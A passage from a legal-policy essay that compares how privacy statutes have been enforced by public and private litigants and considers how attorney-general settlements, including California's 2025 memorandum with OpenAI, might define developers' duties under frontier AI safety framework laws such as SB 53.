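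There may be no cases partly because the law forbids less. It excludes data generated from photographs and videos, and so most facial recognition of the kind Facebook used, and it exempts collection for security purposes. Companies could also be complying, or the attorney general's office could have settled matters privately. As with the California attorney general's silence over GPT-5.3-Codex, the lack of cases does not show which explanation is right.

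Washington later took the other approach in its My Health My Data Act of 2023, which covers health information, including some biometric data, and lets consumers sue. The main duties took effect for larger companies on 31 March 2024, and the first private suit, against Amazon, followed in February 2025. That is about 11 months, compared with more than nine years under the older act. Who enforces each act cannot fully explain the difference, because the newer act also covers much more information.

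### One California statute with two kinds of enforcement

The California Consumer Privacy Act allows a cleaner comparison because it provides for both private lawsuits and government enforcement in the same courts. Consumers can sue only over certain data breaches, for $100 to $750 per consumer per incident before adjustment for inflation. They cannot sue over violations of the act's other duties, such as disclosing what a business does with personal data and letting people refuse its sale, or use those violations as the basis for a claim under another law.

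The attorney general has been able to enforce the act since July 2020. Between August 2022 and February 2026, the office announced seven settlements:

- Sephora, August 2022, $1.2 million: the retailer allegedly sold customers' data without telling them and ignored automated requests to opt out.
- DoorDash, February 2024, $375,000: the delivery company allegedly traded customers' data with other businesses without notice.
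- Tilting Point Media, June 2024, $500,000: the company allegedly collected children's data through a mobile game. The Los Angeles city attorney joined this case.
- Healthline, July 2025, $1.55 million: the health website allegedly kept sharing data after readers had opted out.
- Sling TV, October 2025, $530,000: the streaming service allegedly made opting out too difficult.
- Jam City, November 2025, $1.4 million: the games company allegedly offered no way to opt out inside its apps.
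- Disney, February 2026, $2.75 million: the company allegedly failed to apply opt-outs across all of a customer's devices and services.

The total is about $8.3 million over three and a half years. In each case the company agreed to a judgment, so no judge had to decide whether it had broken the law. The attorney general does not appear to have litigated any case under the act to a ruling on the merits.

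The attorney general is no longer the only public enforcer. The California Privacy Protection Agency can impose fines itself, and in 2025 Honda agreed to pay $632,500 and the retailer Tractor Supply agreed to pay $1.35 million. Adding a second enforcer has led to more cases but no contested ruling on those duties. The agency's best-known appellate decision came in a suit the California Chamber of Commerce brought against it to delay new privacy regulations. The Court of Appeal ruled for the agency in February 2024, but decided only when it could start enforcing the regulations.

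Consumers have brought hundreds of data breach suits, and federal trial judges have had to interpret the small part of the act that consumers can enforce. In *Shah v. Capital One* (2025), a judge let customers proceed on the theory that the bank had disclosed their data through tracking software on its website, although no hacker had broken in. That reading could make the private claim much broader than many businesses expected. The ruling does not bind California's courts, but lawyers on both sides can cite it. They have no comparable rulings on the duties that only public enforcers can enforce.

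This comparison is the best evidence that the enforcer matters, since the state and the age of the statute are the same in both sets of cases. It is still imperfect, because a data breach can involve millions of consumers and hundreds of millions of dollars, which gives the parties more reason to fight than a $530,000 opt-out case does.

### Private enforcers also settle

Proposition 65, which California voters passed in 1986, gives reason not to expect too much from private suits. It requires businesses with at least ten employees to warn people before exposing them to any chemical the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. The penalty is up to $2,500 a day for each violation, and a private enforcer keeps a quarter of it and can recover legal fees.

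Private enforcers sent more than 5,000 notices of alleged violations in 2024, and they settle the great majority of the matters they pursue. In 2018 they reported 829 settlements worth about $35 million, roughly three quarters of it in lawyers' fees. A business that can settle for $40,000 or pay far more for a toxicology expert and a trial will usually settle, whether or not it broke the law.

Some Proposition 65 cases do produce court opinions. In *Environmental Law Foundation v. Beech-Nut* (2015), the Court of Appeal let makers of baby food average a child's exposure to lead over several days instead of counting each day separately. The ruling addressed the substance of the duty, so every food company in the state could use it. Over almost four decades, the courts have published several dozen opinions on Proposition 65, which is a lot of law but very few opinions for tens of thousands of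 notices.

Maatman and Riley describe something similar in newer privacy cases. Some plaintiffs' lawyers look for websites with tracking software, send the owners template letters demanding money, and delay suing in the hope of a quick settlement. Others use mass arbitration, which Privacy World describes as bringing thousands of nearly identical arbitration claims against one company so that it owes large fees. Neither method produces a precedent. Both lawyers defend such cases for a living and may exaggerate how mechanical the cases are, but the incentive they describe is real.

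More rulings don't necessarily make the law clearer. The federal Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 forbids video providers from disclosing what an identifiable customer has watched. In May 2025, the federal appeals court in New York held that this covers only information an ordinary person could use to identify the viewer. The same year, a federal judge in Wisconsin rejected that test and accepted that coded identifiers count if a company like Facebook could trace them to a person. A business with customers in both states faces conflicting rulings on what it may disclose. Maatman and Riley think such disagreement encourages further suits.

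### The record in one table

The table gives the figures for each statute. The privacy act has two rows because different people enforce its two parts.

| Statute | In force since | Who may sue | Sum per violation | Suits | Published rulings on the duty | Money recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois biometric act | 2008 | Anyone aggrieved | $1,000, or $5,000 if intentional or reckless | About 2,900 by the end of 2025, 150 of them in 2025 | Two by the state's highest court, more from lower and federal courts | $207 million in 2024 and $136.6 million in 2025 |
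| Texas biometric statute | 2009 (original rule 2001) | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 | Two that led to announced settlements | No appellate ruling known | $2.775 billion, part of it for other claims |
| Washington biometric statute | 2017 | Attorney general | Up to $7,500 | None known | None known | None known |
| California privacy act, general duties | 2020 | Attorney general; the privacy agency can also fine | $2,663, or $7,988 if intentional or involving a minor | Seven settled by the attorney general, August 2022 to February 2026 | None known from a contested case by the attorney general | About $8.3 million from those seven |
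| California privacy act, data breaches | 2020 | Consumers | $107 to $799 per consumer and incident | Hundreds | Mostly from federal trial courts | No reliable total |
| Proposition 65 | 1986 | Public prosecutors, and private enforcers after notice | Up to $2,500 a day | More than 5,000 notices in 2024 | Several dozen opinions, not all on the duty | About $35 million in private settlements in 2018 |

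### How far the comparison reaches

In the three rows where only public bodies can enforce the duty, no known appellate ruling interprets it, after a combined total of more than 30 years. The three rows with private suits have many rulings. This fits the prediction that exclusive public enforcement makes interpretation rare, but the statutes differ in several other ways, some of which could explain much of the pattern.

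The most important factor is money. Illinois gave people the right to sue under its biometric privacy law in 2008, and for nine years they filed about two suits a year. Filings surged once lawyers saw that they could collect thousands of dollars per person without proving harm, then fell by about 65% after the legislature reduced the likely awards. The right to sue stayed the same throughout. Some of the decline may have come from companies learning to obtain consent, but the timing suggests that the size of the award matters at least as much as who can claim it.

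Frontier AI framework laws also have far fewer possible defendants. Any Illinois employer with a fingerprint clock could break the biometric act, and any company that sells goods in California has to consider Proposition 65, but there are perhaps a dozen large frontier developers. Even if each broke its framework once a year and was sued every time, courts would get about 12 cases a year, compared with 427 under the Illinois act at its peak.

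Framework suits could produce more published opinions per suit, though. Many of the Illinois suits were near copies of one another, brought against different employers over the same kind of clock, so one ruling from the Illinois Supreme Court answered the same question for hundreds of them. The estimate for private suits under SB 53 assumed one published opinion for every ten suits. In Illinois, the rate would be only about one in 50 even if lower and federal appeals courts had added 50 opinions to the seven from the state's highest court. Framework suits would differ more from each other, and each defendant could afford to appeal, so their rate could be anywhere between one in 50 and one in ten.

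Violations of these laws are also easier to discover than framework breaches. Mrs Rosenbach learned of the thumb scan from her son on the day it happened, and anyone can test whether a website's opt-out link works. A customer can't see whether a developer ran a safety test, so private plaintiffs would miss many breaches.

Another difference is that legislatures wrote the biometric and privacy duties in words that apply to every company, while each developer writes its own framework. A ruling on "collect" therefore settled the point for all of Illinois, but a ruling on one developer's framework would settle much less.

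Litigation in one state can also influence enforcement in another. Texas sued Meta after a private suit by Illinois users had shown what such a case was worth, and it might have waited longer without their example. An attorney general who enforces a framework law will have no private litigation in another state to follow, because New York and Illinois also bar private suits under their framework laws. The closest substitute would be an earlier case brought by another state's attorney general.

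Frontier developers face private suits under the older laws. In 2026 a user filed a proposed class action in Illinois against the operator of the Grok chatbot, alleging that it illegally collects biometric data from face photographs that people upload for editing (Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans*). Each class member could recover $1,000 to $5,000. A private claim under California's Unfair Competition Law based on a framework breach would offer no damages, so the lawyers who filed thousands of fingerprint cases would have little interest in it. The most likely plaintiffs would be nonprofits like those that sued in 2026, which want an injunction and can bring only a few cases at a time.

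## How settlements would define the duty

All seven privacy settlements that California's attorney general announced were agreed judgments, and SB 53 cases would probably end the same way. No court would then rule on what the developer's framework required, so other developers would have to look for an answer in a settlement that the state's and the company's lawyers wrote together.

### Four ways to close a case

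California's attorney general usually settles through a stipulated judgment. The attorney general files a complaint, often on the same day as the settlement, and both sides ask a judge to sign the terms. The judge hears no witnesses. In *California State Automobile Association v. Superior Court* (1990), the California Supreme Court said that a judge may reject terms that violate public policy or rest on a legal error. Otherwise, judges tend to accept the terms. The judge's signature turns them into a court order, so a company that disobeys them risks contempt. If the order is an injunction under the UCL, an intentional breach can also bring a civil penalty of up to $6,000, and each day of a continuing breach counts separately.

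Under section 63(15) of the Executive Law, New York's attorney general can avoid going to court by accepting an assurance of discontinuance, which no judge reviews. If the company breaks the assurance and the state then sues, evidence of the breach counts as initial proof that the company violated the underlying law, and the company has to rebut it. If a developer promised in an assurance to give outside testers three weeks with every model and later gave them two, the state could present the missing week as proof of a RAISE Act violation, even if the developer's framework never mentioned three weeks.

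A memorandum of understanding is closer to a contract. It is suitable when a company needs an official's approval and there is no lawsuit to settle.

Finally, an office that drops an investigation may send the company a closing letter. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, publishes some of these. In 2014 its staff told Verizon that they were closing an inquiry into internet routers the company had shipped with outdated encryption. Their reasons included that Verizon had changed the settings and contacted customers. Other companies could learn from the letter that outdated encryption might bring an investigation and that fixing it early helps. California's attorney general could have used a similar letter to explain what the office thought of OpenAI's reading of its own framework in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

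| | Stipulated judgment | Assurance of discontinuance | Memorandum of understanding | Closing letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Both sides and a judge | Attorney general and company | Attorney general and company | The investigating office |
| Judge's review | Light | None | None | None |
| Public? | Normally, as a court record | Usually, by the office's choice | If the parties choose | Often not |
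| Admission of fault | Rare | Rare | Rare | None, and no finding of innocence |
| After a breach | Contempt and possible penalties | Initial proof of a violation in a new suit | A suit to enforce the agreement | Nothing to breach, but the office can reopen the case |

### What companies usually promise

*The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) lists the usual terms of the FTC's privacy settlements. The company agrees to stop the practice at issue. It may also have to notify customers, delete data, or set up a written privacy or security programme and put someone in charge of it. An independent assessor often checks the programme every two years. The company also keeps records and notifies the FTC of mergers and similar changes. Most companies paid nothing, and the rest paid between $1,000 and $35 million.

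Many of these orders last 20 years, though some terms end sooner. The operator of Skidekids, a children's website, had to follow most terms of its order for five years and keep records for eight. State settlements contain similar terms and usually release the company from further claims by that state over the same conduct.

Breaking a settlement can cost a company far more than the conduct that led to it. Facebook paid no penalty when it settled the FTC's privacy charges in 2011, but in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion, mainly for violating that settlement.

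### A settlement over a skipped test

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to obtain "appropriate external evaluations before deploying a major new model". It then offers paying customers a preview of a model that no outside laboratory has tested. The developer says a preview is not a deployment and the model was only a small update. California's attorney general disagrees, and neither side wants a trial.

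The attorney general and the developer might agree on a stipulated judgment in which the developer admits nothing and pays $750,000. After each release, a senior executive would certify under oath that the tests took place. An outside engineer, whom the state approves and the developer pays, would check the testing records every six months. The judgment would end after five years. Its main terms would replace the framework's vague words with specific ones.

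| Words in the framework | Term in the settlement | What the developer could otherwise do by amending |
|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate" | Tests for help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and for loss of control | Drop one of the four subjects |
| "External" | A laboratory that earns less than 10% of its income from the developer | Use a close business partner |
| "Before deploying" | Results arrive five working days before anyone outside the company can use the model, previews included | Test after release |
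| "Major new model" | Any model that beats its last tested predecessor on an agreed set of benchmarks | Exempt anything it calls an update |

The state could obtain these terms even though SB 53 does not provide for injunctions. The US Supreme Court held in *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986) that the parties to a federal case may agree to more than the court could have ordered after a trial. California's attorney general would probably still add a UCL claim, because the UCL clearly allows injunctions.

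SB 53 lets a developer delete the promise from its framework at any time, as long as it publishes and justifies the change. Under the judgment, the developer could still do this, but it would have to run the tests for five years anyway.

The attorney general could go further and require the developer to write the new terms into its framework and keep them there. A late test would then breach both the order and the framework duty. If customers used a model for 20 days before its test, the UCL penalty for breaking the order could reach $120,000, while SB 53 would allow up to $1 million for a single violation. The developer would resist this clause, so a compromise might let it amend the framework after giving the state 30 days' notice. That would preserve its statutory freedom to make changes but give the attorney general time to object.

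One could object that the Legislature deliberately left the content of frameworks to developers, so an attorney general should not write it through settlements. This objection is much weaker when the developer agreed to the settlement and could have gone to trial instead. It is stronger if the developer signed mainly to escape a much larger UCL claim over something else.

### The 2025 agreements with OpenAI

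No attorney general had announced a settlement under a framework law by early December 2026. The nearest precedent is a pair of agreements that California and Delaware made with OpenAI in October 2025, when the company wanted to restructure. OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches human ability, benefits all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and OpenAI's mission makes everyone a beneficiary. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state.

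OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business. Under pressure from the Delaware and California attorneys general, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a review of more than a year, for which Attorney General Kathy Jennings hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. She then issued a Statement of No Objection. California instead used a memorandum, which a senior lawyer from each side signed on 27 October.

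The safety terms in California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) mostly settle who makes decisions:

- On safety and security, the directors of the for-profit company may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit and has an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety.
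- The committee can halt a release even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives its safety information.
- OpenAI will continue its efforts to reduce risks to teenagers and others.

SB 53 also requires frameworks to cover risk thresholds, so the memorandum lets the committee demand more caution than the framework requires. But the memorandum does not oblige the committee to do so, or oblige OpenAI to run any particular test.

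California can monitor the agreement by meeting with the company's senior staff at least quarterly and with a committee of the nonprofit's board twice a year. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before certain changes, such as a change of control or a move out of the state, and must pay for experts to help the attorney general review them. The San Francisco Superior Court decides disputes. The memorandum has no end date, and neither side can end it alone. It also has no schedule of penalties and no independent monitor.

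Critics gave the deal mixed reviews. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported complaints that it was full of holes. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), whose signatories include Tyler Whitmer of LASST and Nathan Calvin of Encode, called the deal a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal. The signatories thought specific terms and regular meetings might lead to more oversight in practice than the attorneys general had exercised before. But they noted that the committee's powers depend partly on "current practice" before the restructuring, which OpenAI had apparently described in an unpublished September 2024 document.

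OpenAI has kept at least the promise that is easiest to check, which was to ensure within one year that a second director served only on the nonprofit's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review for the deal's first anniversary, called this the bare minimum because the other nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The review also claims that the memorandum requires OpenAI to staff and fund the safety committee properly. The memorandum contains no such express term, though a committee without staff could hardly do the work it describes.

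The hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder test. By then Bonta had a right to regular meetings and "timely information" about OpenAI's operations. He still used subpoenas, and his November complaint accuses the company of withholding details. Delaware also served a subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). Neither office has publicly gone to court to enforce its 2025 agreement, and the introduction to Bonta's complaint does not mention the memorandum. The memorandum did not block the suit, because both sides had reserved their rights in other litigation.

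The agreements therefore gave the two offices more access but did not replace their ordinary powers. The agreements are an imperfect guide to framework settlements, because OpenAI badly wanted to restructure and needed both attorneys general not to object. A developer facing a $1 million penalty has much less reason to accept conditions on how it is run.

### How the FTC built rules from settlements

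The FTC's experience with privacy is a closer parallel in one respect, because the FTC was enforcing documents that companies had written themselves, as a public body does under SB 53. Companies began publishing privacy policies in the late 1990s, and the FTC treated a broken promise in one as a deceptive practice. Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act, and the companies that the FTC pursued nearly always settled.

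Solove and Hartzog counted more than 170 privacy complaints that the FTC had brought over about 15 years. They reviewed 154, and all but six had an accompanying settlement. Only one case had produced a judicial opinion. Yet they argued that the settlements worked much like common law, the rules that judges develop case by case.

Lawyers used the FTC's settlements to predict what it would do. Chris Wolf, who directed the privacy practice at the law firm Hogan Lovells, told Solove and Hartzog that he read each new settlement immediately. He took the alleged violations to show what the FTC considered illegal, and the orders to show, at least sometimes, what it considered best practice. Solove and Hartzog found that the FTC rarely strayed far from its earlier settlements, though it did not have to follow them, so this was a sensible approach.

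Through settlements, the FTC expanded a duty to keep privacy promises into a duty to have reasonable security before any court had ruled on the change. In 2002 it settled with the drug company Eli Lilly, which had promised confidentiality and then revealed the email addresses of 669 users of a reminder service for Prozac patients. In 2005 it settled with BJ's Wholesale Club over poor protection of card data, although it did not accuse the retailer of breaking any promise.

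The FTC's 2004 settlement with Gateway Learning is even closer to the problem of amended frameworks. The company, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, had promised not to share customers' data. It later rented out the data and rewrote its policy to allow this. The FTC alleged that it was unfair to apply the new policy to data from customers who had relied on the old one. Gateway paid only $4,608, but privacy lawyers concluded from the case that a company should not weaken a promise retroactively. An attorney general could use a settlement to establish a similar rule that a developer could not drop a promised test for a model it was already preparing to release.

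*FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC "Common Law" of Data Security* questions whether more than 50 separate data security settlements amount to common law in the traditional sense. It argues that the FTC's process differs so much from ordinary litigation that it probably leads to different rules. A company that settles has usually stopped making the best argument against the agency's position, which a judge would hear in a contested case.

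### Vague orders and fair notice

A settlement can replace one vague promise with another. The FTC's case against LabMD, a medical testing company, shows this risk, although LabMD fought the case instead of settling. Its billing manager had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, exposing a file of patients' personal information. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such data.

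In *LabMD v Fed Trade Commission* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out the order as too vague to enforce. The judges imagined a later hearing at which the FTC accused LabMD of leaving out a safeguard. One expert would testify that a reasonable programme needed it, an equally qualified expert would disagree, and the judge would have no basis in the order for choosing between them. If the judge sided with the FTC, the agency could return repeatedly to allege other missing safeguards, and the court would end up helping to run the company.

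Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) noted that most of the FTC's existing data security settlements had similar wording, so the LabMD decision put them in doubt too. A company that agreed to vague terms may have weaker grounds to object than LabMD did, but a judge would still struggle to decide whether it had complied. The FTC soon began writing more specific orders that required measures such as encryption, access controls and yearly staff training.

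An attorney general who made a developer promise "adequate" evaluations would have the same problem. A list of tests and deadlines is much easier to enforce, but it may be out of date within a year. The imagined settlement could therefore let the two sides agree in writing to replace a test, and the judge would decide only if they disagreed.

A settlement's specific terms still bind only the company that signs it. Federal law lets the FTC seek penalties from others who knowingly do what it found illegal in an earlier order, but only if that order came from a contested case rather than a settlement. The framework laws give attorneys general no comparable power, even after a contested case.

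A settlement might still warn other companies about what the law requires. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia considered this in *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), after hackers had broken into the hotel company's systems three times and stolen card data from more than 619,000 customers. Wyndham argued that it had no fair notice of the security the FTC expected. The court agreed that earlier settlement orders were of little use as notice, because the companies had admitted nothing and the orders dealt with their future conduct. But it found the accompanying complaints more helpful, since they described practices the FTC considered unlawful, some very similar to Wyndham's. The court let the case proceed, and Wyndham settled four months later.

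For framework cases, this suggests that an attorney general should publish a detailed complaint with every settlement. Other developers can learn what the state considers a violation if the complaint explains how the company skipped its test and which words in its framework the state thinks it broke. A list of new duties shows them only what one company agreed to do. A developer that breaks its own clear promise can hardly complain that it lacked notice, but one that interprets an ambiguous word differently from how it was interpreted in a rival's settlement could.

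### Would settlements become the working standard?

Settlements could define the duty because there would be very few court rulings to consult. Lawyers for perhaps a dozen developers would study any settlement closely, and the attorney general's staff would probably reuse its wording in the next case. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will have to judge whether developers have "substantially complied", and an auditor who needed a definition of an outside evaluation might well take one from a settlement.

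A single settlement can define a legal duty in practice, as happened under California's privacy act. In the case Sephora settled in 2022, the attorney general argued that a retailer "sells" personal data when it lets other companies track its customers in return for analytics or advertising services. No judge ruled on that argument, but privacy lawyers began warning their clients that common tracking tools could count as a sale.

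The main objection is that there may be too few settlements to define the duty. The earlier estimate, which uses invented inputs, implies only 2.7 settlements a decade in California. The FTC brought about 11 privacy complaints a year, roughly 40 times that rate. Assurances in New York and settlements reached before a suit would raise the number, but probably not close to the FTC's.

Frameworks also differ from one another more than privacy policies did, since thousands of websites used nearly the same words to promise not to share data. If OpenAI settles a dispute over its risk tiers, the terms may give little guidance to a developer that does not use tiers. Developers also have other sources of guidance, including New York's future regulations and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is much more detailed than SB 53.

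Bargaining power also makes settlements a less reliable guide to what the duty requires. A developer might accept a strict monitor to end a scandal quickly before selling shares, or an attorney general might accept weak terms because the one-year deadline is near. Neither result would reveal much about what the framework required. The California suit against OpenAI could settle on detailed rules for sandboxes, but even those would show only what OpenAI accepted in a case about deception, unfairness and nuisance.

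Settlements therefore seem likely to become the working standard for questions most developers face, such as when a release begins, who counts as an outside evaluator and how quickly to report a missed test. Few developers would want to adopt a looser interpretation than the one in the last settlement. Settlements seem less likely to standardize how much risk a developer may accept, because each framework sets its own thresholds and a developer would fight hard before letting an attorney general change them.

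### What stays secret

Settlements can define the duty only if developers can read them. California's court rules presume that court records are open, and a judge must find an overriding interest before sealing one. Those rules do not cover a settlement that is never filed in court. Even public terms can refer to documents that are not public, as OpenAI's memorandum does for the powers of its safety committee.

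The evidence is more likely to stay hidden. State law limits what California's investigators may disclose, so whatever they leave out of the complaint usually stays in their files. Suppose the public learns only that a developer paid $750,000 over a late evaluation. That would seem harsh if a clerical error delayed the evaluation by two hours, but very lenient if executives had ordered staff to release a model they knew was untested. Voters could not tell which was true, and other developers would not know what to avoid. Another state investigating the same release might have to gather the evidence again.

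Some secrecy in a settlement is reasonable, but the reasons for it justify sealing only a technical appendix, not the account of what happened. A developer that knows the exact questions in a dangerous-capability test can train its model to pass, and a description of a weak sandbox could help an attacker. Companies may also hand over more documents if they expect the state to keep them confidential.

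Judges might not insist that a settlement include an account of the facts. In 2011 a federal judge, Jed Rakoff, refused to approve a $285 million settlement between the Securities and Exchange Commission and Citigroup because he had no established facts to judge it by. An appeals court overruled him in 2014, reasoning that "consent decrees are primarily about pragmatism". That decision does not bind state judges, but they have the same practical reasons to approve a deal that both sides want. The attorney general is usually the only person in the negotiation with a duty to the public, and so the only one likely to demand that the account be published.

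### When two states settle differently

New York could settle with the same developer over the same release on different terms, and the developer could often satisfy both settlements. If California required 10 working days of outside testing and New York required 20, the developer would allow 20 everywhere, since it is unlikely to release a model in one state and hold it back in the other. The stricter settlement would then govern that developer's releases nationwide.

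If California's settlement treated a preview as a deployment and New York's did not, another developer with similar wording in its framework could cite New York's. Neither settlement would bind that developer, so it would have an incentive to adopt the more lenient reading until a state objected. No court would have to reconcile the settlements, because each concerns a different state's law.

Sometimes a developer could not obey its settlements with two states at once. The New York settlement might require it to publish a laboratory's findings within 30 days, while the California settlement required it to keep them confidential for security reasons. The developer would have to persuade one attorney general to change the terms, or ask the California judge to modify the judgment.

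States have reached separate settlements with the same company before. After attorneys general accused Google of misleading people about location tracking, 40 states settled jointly for $391.5 million in 2022. Arizona had already settled alone for $85 million, and California settled alone for $93 million in 2023. The amounts varied much more than the conduct terms, which mostly required Google to explain its tracking more clearly.

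Attorneys general can also prevent conflicts by working together. California and Delaware coordinated their reviews of OpenAI and obtained nearly the same safety terms, although California also got a promise about the company's headquarters. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of 42 attorneys general was investigating the company's user safety, data practices and child protection. A state that settles first can also ask for a clause that gives it any better terms a later state obtains. But a joint settlement would give developers only one interpretation, while separate cases might give them three to compare, and a mistake in it would affect every state that signed.
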